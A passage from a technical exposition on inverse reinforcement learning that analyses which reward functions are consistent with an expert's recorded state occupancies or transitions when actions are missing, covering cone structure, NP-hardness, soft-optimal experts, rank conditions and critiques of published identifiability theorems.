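Suppose first that the observer did record the actions and so knows μ. Call the square bracket in the linear-program identity the loss, L(s,a). As before, a reward fits if some V makes the loss zero for every action the policy takes and non-negative for the rest, so the rewards that fit are

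r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] − L(s,a).

A reward that fits can be built by choosing any V and then lowering the reward of each action the policy never takes by any amount. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a general version of this decomposition that also covers soft-optimal experts and experts who must obey safety constraints.

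The rewards form a convex cone, so adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another reward that fits. The cone has one free number per state, from V, plus one non-negative number for each unused action in each state. For the agent that always presses "go 1", this gives 2 + 2 = 4 numbers, so all four rewards can vary, within limits set by inequalities. For a policy that uses both buttons in both states, only the two numbers from V remain. An exactly optimal expert mixes buttons only when they are equally good, so these rewards make every policy optimal and don't explain why the expert follows this one.

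### A union of cones

If the record omits the actions and shows d(1) = 0.5, the compatible policies press "go 1" with probability p in state 0 and 1 − p in state 1. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the policy uses both buttons in both states, and its cone contains only the rewards that make every policy optimal. Those rewards also belong to the cones of the two extreme policies, always trying to stay put (p = 0) and always trying to switch (p = 1). The set of consistent rewards is therefore the union of the "stay" and "switch" cones.

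This union is not convex. Take a staying reward that gives 1 for pressing the button that names the current state, and a switching reward that gives 3 for pressing "go 1" in state 0 and nothing otherwise. Under the switching reward, the agent does best by pressing "go 1" in state 0 to get the reward and "go 0" in state 1 to return. The table gives the normalised total, Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a), for each policy.

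| Policy | Staying reward | Switching reward | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "go 1" | 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Always "go 0" | 0.65 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Try to stay put | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Try to switch | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both rewards fit the record, but their average does not. Under the average, the only optimal policy is "always go 1", which spends 65% of its time in state 1. Every policy with d(1) = 0.5 has an occupancy that mixes the last two rows, so it gets at most 0.75. For some other pairs of rewards that fit the record, the average fits too. If the switching reward instead gives 1 for pressing the button that names the other state, the average is a constant 0.5, which fits any record.

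Summarising several candidate rewards by their mean, as a Bayesian analysis might, can be misleading. Even if each candidate explains the recorded states, the mean can predict that the expert visits states in different proportions from those recorded.

The consistent reward set is a union of finitely many cones, even though there are usually infinitely many compatible policies. The compatible occupancies form a slice of the occupancy polytope, and the slice is also a polytope. If a reward makes some occupancy in the slice optimal, the optimal occupancies in the slice form a face of it (possibly the whole slice). Every face contains a corner, so the consistent reward set is the union of the cones at the slice's corners. For d(1) = 0.5, the slice is a line segment with "stay" at one end and "switch" at the other.

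At d(1) = 0.65, the slice is a single point, so only "always go 1" is compatible. The consistent reward set is therefore the cone for that policy, described earlier by two inequalities. Recording the actions would not have ruled out any more rewards.

In between, at d(1) = 0.6, the slice is again a segment. At one end, the expert always presses "go 1" in state 1 and presses it 58% of the time in state 0. At the other end, it always presses "go 1" in state 0 and presses it 72% of the time in state 1. An exactly optimal expert would mix the two buttons in a state only if they were tied there. The rewards consistent with d(1) = 0.6 are those that make "always go 1" optimal and have a tie in at least one state. Ties are a coincidence in an unrestricted reward, so an exactly optimal expert will almost always have d(1) equal to 0.35, 0.5 or 0.65, and in this example the missing actions matter only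 at 0.5.

### Some compatible policies or all of them

A reward is in the consistent set if at least one compatible policy is optimal for it. Under a stricter definition, where every compatible policy must be optimal, the set would be the intersection of the policies' cones instead of their union. The intersection is convex and easy to compute. It equals the cone of any compatible policy that uses all the actions found across the compatible policies, such as an equal mixture of the corners of the slice.

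The two definitions agree at d(1) = 0.65, because there is only one compatible policy, but they differ greatly at d(1) = 0.5. The policy with p = 0.5 uses both buttons in both states, so the "all" definition leaves only the rewards under which every policy is optimal.

An observer who wants to know which rewards the record rules out should use the "some" definition. The expert followed a policy that was optimal for its true reward, so the "some" set always contains that reward. The "all" set can exclude it, as it would if the expert above had the staying reward.

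The "all" definition suits an observer who wants a guarantee that any reward satisfying it makes the expert's actual policy optimal, whichever compatible policy that was. It also suits an observer who has independent reason to believe that the expert did not care how it produced the recorded states.

The two definitions agree for rewards that depend only on what the record contains. If the observer knows ρ and the reward has the form r(s,s′), all compatible policies earn the same total reward, so if one is optimal, they all are. The same is true of r(s) when the observer knows d. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) similarly notes that a reward on state transitions cannot distinguish between two actions with the same next-state distribution. The definitions therefore disagree about things like effort, which differ between actions in ways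 that the states don't show. In Yang and colleagues' gridworld, for example, the true reward is in the "some" set but not in the "all" set, which would require every copy of a move on the expert's route to have the same reward as the original.

Someone training a new agent needs a different guarantee, that every optimal policy is compatible. Otherwise the agent could maximise the reward and still visit the wrong states. A constant reward passes the "all" test but fails this one, while at d(1) = 0.5 the staying reward fails the "all" test but passes this one. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2025) studies two such requirements for linear programs in general. Its "optimistic" scenario, in which at least one optimal solution lies in a target set, corresponds to "some". Its "pessimistic" scenario, in which all optimal solutions do, corresponds to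 the trainer's requirement, not to "all".

Checking a single proposed reward against both definitions takes only three linear programs. The first maximises Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) over the whole occupancy polytope, and the other two find the maximum and minimum of the same sum over the compatible slice. The reward passes the "some" test if the slice's maximum equals the overall maximum, and the "all" test if the slice's minimum does. For the average reward in the table, the three values are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.5, so it fails both tests.

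*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under a given reward, rather than only whether the reward fits. The paper assumes that the data include actions, so the shortfall is one number. Without actions it becomes a range, which for the average reward runs from 0.10 to 0.35. An observer who thinks the expert may have been slightly suboptimal could keep any reward whose smallest possible shortfall is below some tolerance.

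### Searching for a consistent reward

Finding a reward is harder than checking one. The unknowns are now μ, r and V, and all the conditions on them are linear except the one that makes μ optimal:

Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₛ ν₀(s)V(s).

When the record includes actions, μ is known and the left-hand side is linear in r. Without actions, μ is unknown too, so the left-hand side multiplies μ by r and the problem is no longer a linear program. Setting every reward to zero always solves it, but finding a more specific solution is difficult, such as the consistent reward closest to an initial guess or one that fits known facts about the expert's preferences.

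Operations researchers call this a partial inverse problem. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) gives the example of a network where the observer sees the flow along only some links. As in the "some" definition, the observer looks for costs that make at least one completion of the flow optimal. The survey formulates the linear case as a bilinear program, one containing products of two unknowns, and notes that researchers have rewritten it as a mixed-integer linear program or solved it by decomposition.

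Buchheim and Duer show that missing information can make the problem harder. For programs with equality constraints and non-negative variables, such as the one in μ, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some choice of parameters, subject to linear constraints, makes a fully specified solution optimal. If the target specifies only one variable, the problem becomes NP-complete, even when only the objective can change. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

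Their proof is about linear programs in general, but its idea also applies to a decision process with missing actions. One example is a corridor with n rooms. At the entrance, the agent can quit and receive a reward of n − ¼, or go in and receive nothing at that step. Each room has two buttons, and both lead to the next room. In room i, the left button gives a reward of xᵢ and the right button gives 1 − xᵢ, both scaled up to cancel the discounting. The observer knows all this except the values of xᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1. The record shows that the expert went in and walked to the end.

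Going in is optimal only if the rewards from the better buttons in the n rooms total at least n − ¼. No button gives more than 1, so the better button in every room must give at least ¾. Each xᵢ is therefore either at least ¾ or at most ¼, and the recorded states don't show which.

Suppose the observer also knows some linear facts about the reward, such as x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. Since each term is at most ¼ or at least ¾, this means at least one of the three switches has a particular setting. Deciding whether any combination of settings satisfies a long list of such conditions is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. So finding a consistent reward under linear side conditions is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems). Knowing the order of the states does not help, because both buttons cause the same transition. If the record had included the buttons, the observer would know which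 button was better in each room, and a linear program could find a consistent reward or show that none exists.

Enumeration can still solve small problems. For every state and action, either μ(s,a) = 0 or L(s,a) = 0, because an optimal policy takes only actions with no loss. Once we fix which of the two holds for each pair, the remaining conditions are linear, so a solver can try every combination and solve a linear program for each. The expert must use at least one action in each state it visits, so if it visits every state, there are (2^|A| − 1)^|S| combinations. That is 9 for the two-state example and about 580 billion for ten states with four actions each.

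Buchheim and Duer use the same enumeration to show that the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of unknown entries in the solution. With ℓ unknown entries, there are 2^ℓ patterns of zeros to try. The search may therefore be manageable if a sensor failed in only a few states and the rest of the log includes actions.

A mixed-integer program hands the guessing to a solver. It introduces a variable z(s,a), which must be 0 or 1, for each state and action, with the constraints

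μ(s,a) ≤ d(s)z(s,a)

L(s,a) ≤ M[1 − z(s,a)].

If z(s,a) = 1, the expert may use the action and its loss must be zero. If z(s,a) = 0, the expert never uses the action and its loss can be anything up to M. When rewards are between −R and R, every policy's value is between −R/(1−γ) and R/(1−γ), so M = 2R/(1−γ) is large enough. In the example with R = 1, M is 4.

A solver can often discard large groups of guesses at once, so this is usually faster than plain enumeration, though the worst case is still exponential. The problem gets harder as γ approaches 1 because M grows, and a large M tends to make it difficult to discard guesses early. With γ = 0.99, M is 200R.

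### Counting rewards for a soft-optimal expert

For an exactly optimal expert, the missing actions add extra cones. For a soft-optimal expert they add dimensions, which are easier to count.

When the record includes actions, Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues applies: as described earlier, each choice of V gives exactly one reward, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a]. The step that needs proof is that V really is the value function for this reward. Let V* be the true value function and let g(s) = [V*(s) − V(s)]/λ. Substituting the reward into the equation for V* gives

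exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)|s,a]).

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so it can't exceed exp(γ max g). At the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ is below 1, max g can't be positive. By the same argument at the state where g is smallest, min g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere and V* = V.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The reward has |S||A| unknown values, and the policy has only |S|(|A|−1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves |S| free numbers, which are the values of V.

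This result depends on the entropy bonus. In an example from the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time, and its policy determines the difference between the two rewards. Replacing the bonus with a penalty on the squared action probabilities makes the agent always take the better action. Lowering the other action's reward by any amount would then leave the policy unchanged, as it would for an exactly optimal expert.

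Without actions, the observer knows only that π is one of the compatible policies. The theorem pairs every reward with exactly one policy and one function V, so the rewards consistent with a record correspond one-to-one with pairs (π, V), where π is a compatible policy that uses every action and V is any function. The dimension of the set of consistent rewards is therefore the dimension of the set of compatible policies plus |S|.

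For a recorded state occupancy, adding |S| to the earlier count of degrees of freedom, with k again the dimension of the space of action-independent potentials, gives

|S||A| − (|S|−k).

For recorded transitions, each state has |A| − m(s) degrees of freedom, where m(s) is the number of linearly independent next-state distributions there. Adding these up, together with |S|, gives

|S||A| − Σₛ [m(s) − 1].

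| Record | Dimension of the consistent reward set | Two buttons | With "toss" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | \|S\| | 2 | 2 |
| State transitions | \|S\|\|A\| − Σₛ [m(s) − 1] | 2 | 4 |
| State occupancy | \|S\|\|A\| − (\|S\| − k) | 3 | 5 |

These counts assume that the expert visits every state. The original buttons have linearly independent effects, so recorded transitions give the same information as recorded actions. Adding "toss" introduces two unknown rewards, one in each state. If the record includes actions, it contains two new frequencies, and the dimension stays at 2. Without actions, the record has no new data to constrain these rewards, so they can take any value.

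State occupancies constrain the rewards especially poorly when there are many actions, because they supply at most |S| − 1 equations regardless of the number of unknown rewards. A task with 100 states, four actions with independent effects in each state, and only constant action-independent potentials has 400 unknown rewards. Recording the actions or the transitions leaves 100 of them free, while recording only the state occupancy leaves 301.

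The extra rewards can even rank the actions differently. Consider two soft-optimal experts with λ = 1, each of which gets equal rewards for "go 0" and "go 1". In both states, the first expert's reward for "toss" is 2.08 higher than for the other buttons, so it presses "toss" 80% of the time. The second expert's reward for "toss" is 0.69 lower, so it presses "toss" 20% of the time. Both experts move to state 1 half the time from either state, so no record of states can show whether an expert likes or dislikes "toss".

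With two buttons and d(1) = 0.5, the three-dimensional set has a simple equation. The expert presses "go 1" in state 0 as often as it presses "go 0" in state 1. Since V(s) = Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s), the log terms for these two choices are equal, and V(1) − V(0) = Q(1,go 0) − Q(0,go 1). The other two choices also have equal probabilities, so V(1) − V(0) = Q(1,go 1) − Q(0,go 0) as well. Writing out Q and solving each equation for V(1) − V(0) gives

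[r(1,go 1) − r(0,go 0)] / 0.7 = [r(1,go 0) − r(0,go 1)] / 1.3.

That is one equation in four unknowns, without λ. The staying reward satisfies it because both sides are zero. The reward that gives 1 for pressing the other state's button also satisfies it. The switching reward in the earlier table does not satisfy it. An exactly optimal expert with that reward has d(1) = 0.5, but a soft-optimal one lapses more often in state 1 than in state 0, which moves d(1) away from 0.5.

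This equation is linear because of the symmetry at d(1) = 0.5, so averaging two of its solutions gives another solution. At d(1) = 0.6, for example, the consistent rewards form a curved surface, and averages can again fall outside it.

### Recent work on feasible reward sets

Researchers now usually call the set of rewards that explain an expert's behavior the "feasible reward set". The main recent results rely on data that include actions. Using trajectories of states and actions, Lazzati and colleagues show that estimating the feasible set becomes impractical when the state space is large, even if the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They avoid this problem by measuring the degree to which a reward explains the expert's behavior, and they give efficient algorithms for doing so.

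Kim and colleagues combine several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, they find the set of rewards under which its occupancy is within a stated distance of optimal, and they intersect these sets. Adding demonstrators can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, they can recover rewards that suit an optimal demonstrator even if none of the actual ones is close to optimal. Their method requires each demonstrator's state-action occupancy. Without actions, each demonstrator contributes a family of sets, one for each compatible policy. Intersecting these families would still rule out rewards, but the result need not be convex, and their linear program would no longer apply.

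*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results for soft-optimal experts to continuous states and actions. It also shows that, for these experts and rewards linear in known features, a suitably weighted squared error in the estimated reward parameters falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. These demonstrations include actions. More demonstrations cannot reduce the dimensions in the table above, which already assume unlimited data.

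*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a "state-only feasible reward set", where "state-only" refers to a restriction on the reward. The definition does not cover records without actions.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) covers an assumption from econometrics that leaves only one reward that fits when actions are recorded. The observer picks one "anchor" action in each state and assumes that its reward is known. For instance, an economist might set the payoff from buying nothing to zero. For a known policy, the anchor rewards determine V and therefore every other reward.

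Without recorded actions, the anchors determine V separately for each compatible policy, but not which of those policies the expert followed. In the two-button example, the anchors would reduce the dimension from 2 to 0 for recorded transitions and from 3 to 1 for a recorded state occupancy. With "toss" added, 2 dimensions would remain for recorded transitions and 3 for a recorded state occupancy.

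## Recovering a reward that depends only on the state

Rewards that differ between actions caused most of the difficulty in the last two sections. If the expert's reward r(s) depends only on the current state, the total Σ r(s)μ(s,a) simplifies to Σ r(s)d(s). All compatible policies then earn the same total, so we can decide whether a reward fits without guessing the missing actions.

### A linear program in r and V

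The search for an unrestricted reward was hard because the optimality condition multiplied two unknowns, μ and r. With a reward r(s), the known d takes the place of μ, and the conditions for a consistent reward become linear:

V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] ≥ r(s) for every s and a

Σ d(s)r(s) = (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)V(s).

As before, some V satisfies both conditions exactly when the expert is optimal for r. A task with 100 states and four actions has 200 unknowns and 400 inequalities, which is small for a modern solver. The observer can add any known linear facts about the reward as constraints, and unlike before, this does not cause a combinatorial search.

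The rewards that satisfy these conditions form a single convex cone, so the average of two consistent rewards is also consistent. The state occupancies that policies can produce form a polytope, which is the projection of the occupancy polytope obtained by summing over actions. A state-only reward r is consistent if no point in this projection lies further in the direction r than d does. In the two-state example, the projection is the segment from d(1) = 0.35 to d(1) = 0.65.

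Constant rewards satisfy the conditions for any record, so the program needs a normalisation that excludes them. One that works is

Σ [d(s) − d₀(s)] r(s) = 1,

where d₀ is the state occupancy of a policy that takes every action equally often. A constant reward makes the left-hand side zero, and so does any other reward under which all policies tie. For every other consistent reward the left-hand side is positive, because a policy that takes all the actions is optimal only if they are equally good in every state it visits. Multiplying the reward by a suitable number then brings the left-hand side to 1.

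Choosing buttons at random gives d₀(1) = 0.5. For the record with d(1) = 0.65, the normalisation is therefore 0.15[r(1) − r(0)] = 1, so r(1) exceeds r(0) by 6.67. Shifting and rescaling the reward doesn't affect the optimal policy, so we can write it as r = (0, 1), the reward in the first section's example. As in that example, V = (0.8, 1.8) and both sides of the equation equal 0.65.

The program has no solution for d(1) = 0.6. The normalisation sets the difference between the rewards to 10, and with r = (0, 10) the best policy earns 6.5, while the expert earned only 6. The program also has no solution for d(1) = 0.5, the record of an expert with the staying reward. From such a failure, the observer can conclude that the expert was indifferent between all policies, was not exactly optimal, or cared about something other than the state. Finding a solution is less informative, because the program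 also returns r = (0, 1) for an expert that just likes pressing "go 1".

An observer who suspects that the expert was slightly suboptimal can minimise the difference between the two sides of the equation instead of requiring them to be equal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this kind of minimisation for any convex class of rewards. If some rewards in the class fit, the minimisation returns exactly those. Otherwise, it returns a reward under which the expert's shortfall from optimal is smallest. They assume that the observer knows the state-action occupancy, but for state-only rewards the calculation uses only d. For d(1) = 0.6, the smallest shortfall is 0.5, because the expert earned 1 more than the random policy when it could have earned 1.5 more.

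### Ng and Russell's program

The restriction to r(s) goes back to the first linear program for IRL. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell's 2000 method assumes finitely many states and actions, a deterministic optimal policy that the observer knows, and a reward that depends only on the state. The method represents the reward as a combination of known functions of the state, chosen with the separation heuristic described earlier.

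If the policy is known, r determines V through V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)|s,π(s)]. A reward then fits if, in every state, the expert's action leads to at least as much expected value as any other action. For the policy "always go 1", V(1) − V(0) equals r(1) − r(0), and the condition in both states is 0.6[r(1) − r(0)] ≥ 0, or r(1) ≥ r(0). The program based on d gives the same condition.

This agreement holds whenever an exactly optimal expert visits every state. A state-only reward then fits the expert's policy if and only if it fits d, because the policy's total reward under such a reward depends only on d. Recording the actions would therefore not rule out any more state-only rewards.

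The expert's actions can still matter for choosing among the rewards that fit. Measuring separation by the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one requires knowing which action the expert took. If another action has the same transition probabilities as the expert's, this gap is zero under every state-only reward, so it can't be used to choose among them. The normalisation above still works in that case because it compares state occupancies.

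### Finding the reward of a soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert maximises Σ r(s)d(s) plus λ times the discounted entropy of its action choices. The first term is the same for all compatible policies, so the expert must follow the one with the highest entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this entropy is strictly concave in μ, so only one compatible policy attains the maximum. An observer can therefore work out from unordered snapshots alone how often the expert took each action.

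In Yang and colleagues' gridworld, for example, a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward would use all copies of a move equally often. Their method, IDDM, maximises entropy, which would be exactly right for such an expert.

To find the reward, attach a multiplier V(s) to the flow constraint for each state and maximise the entropy subject to the recorded d. The resulting policy takes each action with probability

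π(a|s) proportional to exp{γE[V(s′)|s,a]/λ},

and V minimises the function

F(V) = λ Σₛ d(s) log Σₐ exp{γE[V(s′)|s,a]/λ} − Σₛ [d(s) − (1−γ)ν₀(s)] V(s).

The derivative of F with respect to V(s) is the discounted flow into s under this policy minus the flow that the record requires. At the minimum the two are equal, so the policy reproduces d. The reward then follows from the value function of a soft-optimal expert:

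r(s) = V(s) − λ log Σₐ exp{γE[V(s′)|s,a]/λ}.

Substituting this reward into F gives (1−γ)Σν₀(s)V(s) − Σd(s)r(s), which is the difference between the two sides of the equation in the linear program. This difference is zero for an exactly optimal expert and λ times the expert's entropy for a soft-optimal one.

F is convex, so it can have more than one minimum only if its curvature is zero in some direction. When V moves in a direction Φ, the curvature of F is γ²/λ times the variance of E[Φ(s′)|s,a] across actions, averaged over the states the expert visits. This is zero only if every action in a state gives the same expected Φ, that is, if Φ is an action-independent potential. Adding such a Φ to V leaves F unchanged and adds Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)|s] to the reward. So if the expert visits every state and the observer knows λ, the state occupancy determines a state-only reward up to action-independent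 potentials.

In the example, suppose that λ = 1 and d(1) = 0.56. The buttons have the same effects from both states, so the expert presses "go 1" with the same probability in each, and d(1) = 0.35 + 0.3q gives a probability of 0.7. The logarithm in the formula for r(s) also has the same value in both states, so r(1) − r(0) = V(1) − V(0). The log odds of pressing "go 1" are 0.3[V(1) − V(0)], and therefore

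r(1) − r(0) = ln(7/3)/0.3 ≈ 2.82.

With λ = 0.1, the same record would give a difference of 0.28. The record determines the ratio of the reward to λ, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't find the scale of the reward.

In this example, only constant potentials keep the reward independent of the action, so the reward is known up to a constant. Without the restriction to state-only rewards, the rewards consistent with the same record formed a three-dimensional set. In the earlier task with 100 states and four actions, the restriction lowers the dimension from 301 to 1.

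### Checking whether the reward depends only on the state

When the expert is soft-optimal, the recorded d provides no evidence that the reward depends only on the state. If some policy that uses all the actions can produce d, some state-only reward explains d perfectly.

An ordered record allows a partial check. Suppose a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1 has the staying reward. It presses the button that names its current state 73% of the time, and d(1) = 0.5. From this d, the procedure above infers that the two states have equal rewards and that the expert chooses at random. A random policy would make 25% of its steps from state 0 to state 1, but only 18% of the recorded steps go that way.

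Cao and colleagues give a general version of this check for an observer who knows the policy. Pick a reference action a₀. A state-only reward exists if and only if some V solves

λ log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] = γ{E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a₀]}

for every state and action. This amounts to |S|(|A|−1) equations in |S| unknowns, so a policy chosen at random will almost never pass. When no exact solution exists, they suggest using the least-squares solution, which in a sense minimises how much the reward depends on the action.

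Passing the check doesn't prove that the expert cares only about the state. As the earlier example of potential shaping showed, a reward for pressing "go 1" can produce the same behaviour as a reward for being in state 1.

### The rank condition

Action-independent potentials can hide real preferences. In the earlier example where the state includes the weather, any reward for the weather has the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)|s], where Φ depends on the weather alone. An expert that likes sunshine can't change the weather, so its behaviour doesn't reveal this preference even when the observer sees the actions.

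To find out whether such potentials exist, take every state and every action other than a₀, and write down the row of differences

P(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a₀).

Stacking these rows gives a matrix with |S|(|A|−1) rows and |S| columns. A potential Φ is action-independent exactly when the matrix times Φ is zero. Every constant Φ satisfies this condition, so the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most |S|−1. If the rank equals |S|−1, the state-only reward is known up to a constant, and if it is lower, other rewards fit equally well.

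Cao and colleagues prove an equivalent condition for an observer who knows the policy. By the duality argument above, the same condition applies when the observer knows only d. Part of their proof shows that a non-constant Φ always changes the reward by an amount that varies between states. In the state where Φ is largest, Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)|s] is at least (1−γ) times that largest value. Where Φ is smallest, it is at most (1−γ) times the smallest value, so the change differs between these two states.

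In the two-state example, both rows are (−0.6, 0.6), so the rank is 1, as required. Buttons that worked only 55% of the time would also meet this requirement, but with the loss of accuracy described earlier.

### The decomposability condition in AIRL

Fu and colleagues give a different condition in Theorem 5.1 of the AIRL paper. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either one in a single step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. They call the dynamics decomposable if all states are linked. They prove that if the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, the dynamics are decomposable, and IRL has recovered a state-only reward r′(s) with the same soft-optimal policy as r, then r′ and r also have the same optimal policy under all other dynamics.

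The proof starts by showing that there is a function f for which

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′)|s,a] − f(s)

for every state and action. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so f is an action-independent potential. The proof then concludes that f has the same value at every state that can follow s. This doesn't follow, because the equation only requires the expected value of f to be the same for every action.

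If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to a single state, so the expected value is the value at that state. The step is therefore valid, and linking all the states makes f constant. The step can fail when transitions are random. Fu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics in a later theorem about the reward that AIRL recovers, but not in Theorem 5.1.

Cao and colleagues point out that the condition is insufficient on some interpretations. In their counterexample, all the states are linked because the only action can lead from any state to any other. The expert has no choices to make, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with several actions, each of which leads to a uniformly random state. In this task, a soft-optimal expert that gets a higher reward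 in one state than in the others behaves exactly like one with a constant reward.

Those examples have either no actions or actions that all do the same thing, but the theorem can also fail when actions have different effects. Suppose there are three states, called left, middle and right. From each state, the "centre" action leads to the middle, and the "ends" action leads to the left or the right with probability ½ each. Each state can lead to any of the three, so all the states are linked.

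Let Φ = (0, 1, 2), listing the states from left to right. The expected value of Φ is 1 after "centre" and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 after "ends". Experts with rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0) are therefore both indifferent between the buttons, and if they are soft-optimal, both press each button half the time. The stacked matrix contains the row (−½, 1, −½) or its negative three times, so its rank is 1 rather than the required 2.

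Now suppose we change "ends" so that it always leads to the right. An agent with the reward (0, 1, 2) now prefers "ends", while an agent with the reward (0, 0, 0) is still indifferent. Their optimal policies differ, which contradicts the theorem.

Cao and colleagues prove a corrected version, in which linking all the states is necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic. The same is true of random dynamics if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent effects equals the number of possible next states. Linear combinations of the actions can then isolate each next state, as a deterministic action would. The three-state example doesn't meet this condition because it has three possible next states but only two actions.

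Fu and colleagues tested recovery on randomly generated tasks with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 in a single state. AIRL, restricted to state-only rewards and given the expert's actions, recovered the true reward up to a constant. The rank condition also predicts this result, because the stacked matrix has 48 rows and its rank is 15 with probability one if the transition probabilities come from a continuous distribution. The experiment therefore can't show whether linking the states would have been enough without the rank condition.

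### Aperiodicity and tasks with a fixed end

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues identify rewards that depend on both the state and the action, in tasks with deterministic dynamics and a fixed end. The expert is soft-optimal, and the observer sees its actions. In this setting, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An observer who knows these probabilities therefore knows the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, up to a common constant. The observer can then find the reward of each state and action by solving linear equations, if the possible trajectories are varied enough.

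They express this requirement using a graph with one node for each combination of state and action, and an arrow from one node to another if the second can follow the first. When a path leads from every node to every other and the task is long enough, the reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, which means that no number greater than one divides the length of every cycle. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to make the graph aperiodic. For a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences from its behaviour in a maze, they recommend letting the mouse stay still.

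When the expert's task has no fixed end, aperiodicity is not enough to identify even a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. The agent can go from A to B or C, but only from B to A and from C to B. The cycles A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths two and three, so the graph is aperiodic, and they show that the reward can be recovered with a horizon of seven steps. If the task goes on forever, the only choice is at A, between B and C, so the stacked matrix has rank 1, but identifying the reward requires rank 2.

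As an example of what the observer misses, let γ = 0.5 and add −0.5 to the reward in A, 1 in B and 0.5 in C. If the agent goes from A to B and back to A, the discounted additions sum to −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0. If it goes through C and then B, they sum to −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0, so the new reward doesn't change the agent's choice. But if the task ends one move after A, the additions sum to 0 for going to B and −0.25 for going to C, so a soft-optimal expert's last choice reveals the difference between the two rewards. Hu and Xin's method also used changes in choices near the end of a task.

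Periodic environments always fail the rank condition. If the states divide into day states and night states that alternate whatever the agent does, a function that is 1 in day states and 0 in night states is an action-independent potential, just like a function of the weather.

### A rank criterion from random matrix theory

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise decomposability as overly restrictive and difficult to verify. They propose a criterion based on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, which averages over the expert's actions. With I as the identity matrix, they claim that AIRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if

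rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Their proof starts from the same equation as the proof of Theorem 5.1. They write b(s) for r′(s) − r(s) and average over the expert's actions to get b = (γP − I)f. They then solve (γP − I)f = 0, let γ approach 1, and conclude that f is constant.

The only restriction on f was that b(s) be the same for every action, and averaging over the actions removes it. Any f then satisfies the averaged equation for some b. Setting b to zero hides this problem by assuming that the two rewards are equal, when the aim was to show that they differ only by a constant.

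The three-state example shows that the criterion can hold when recovery fails. If the true reward is (0, 1, 0), an exactly optimal expert always presses "centre", so every row of P is (0, 1, 0) and P − I has rank 2, as the criterion requires. For a soft-optimal expert, the rows of P are also identical, and the rank is again 2. The reward (0, 2, 2) equals the true reward plus (0, 1, 2), so it gives the same policy for every γ below 1. These two rewards don't differ by a constant, so recovery still fails as γ approaches 1.

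The ambiguity can also cause serious errors when the dynamics change. Adding (0, 1, 2) twice to the true reward gives (0, 3, 4), which still makes "centre" the better button in the original task. If "ends" is changed so that it always leads to the right, an exactly optimal agent with this reward goes right and stays there, earning a true reward of zero.

The criterion is not necessary either. For example, an agent at a junction may wait or go through one of two doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. P − I has a row of zeros for each room, so its rank is 1, while the criterion requires 2. But the three options at the junction have linearly independent effects, so the stacked matrix has rank 2, and a soft-optimal expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The rank of P − I depends on how many separate groups of states the expert can get trapped in, not on whether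 the actions have different effects.

The paper's result about random matrices doesn't depend on this proof. Zhang and colleagues treat each row of P as drawn uniformly at random from all probability distributions. They study the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. As the number of states grows, one singular value is exactly zero and the others approach 1, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. They conclude that rewards are robustly recoverable in large environments, and that the reinforcement learning algorithm used within AIRL is the cause when transfer works poorly.

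They are right that the reward is recoverable in environments like these, but for a different reason. If the rows of two actions' transition matrices are drawn independently at random, the difference between the matrices has rank |S|−1 with probability one, so the rank condition holds.

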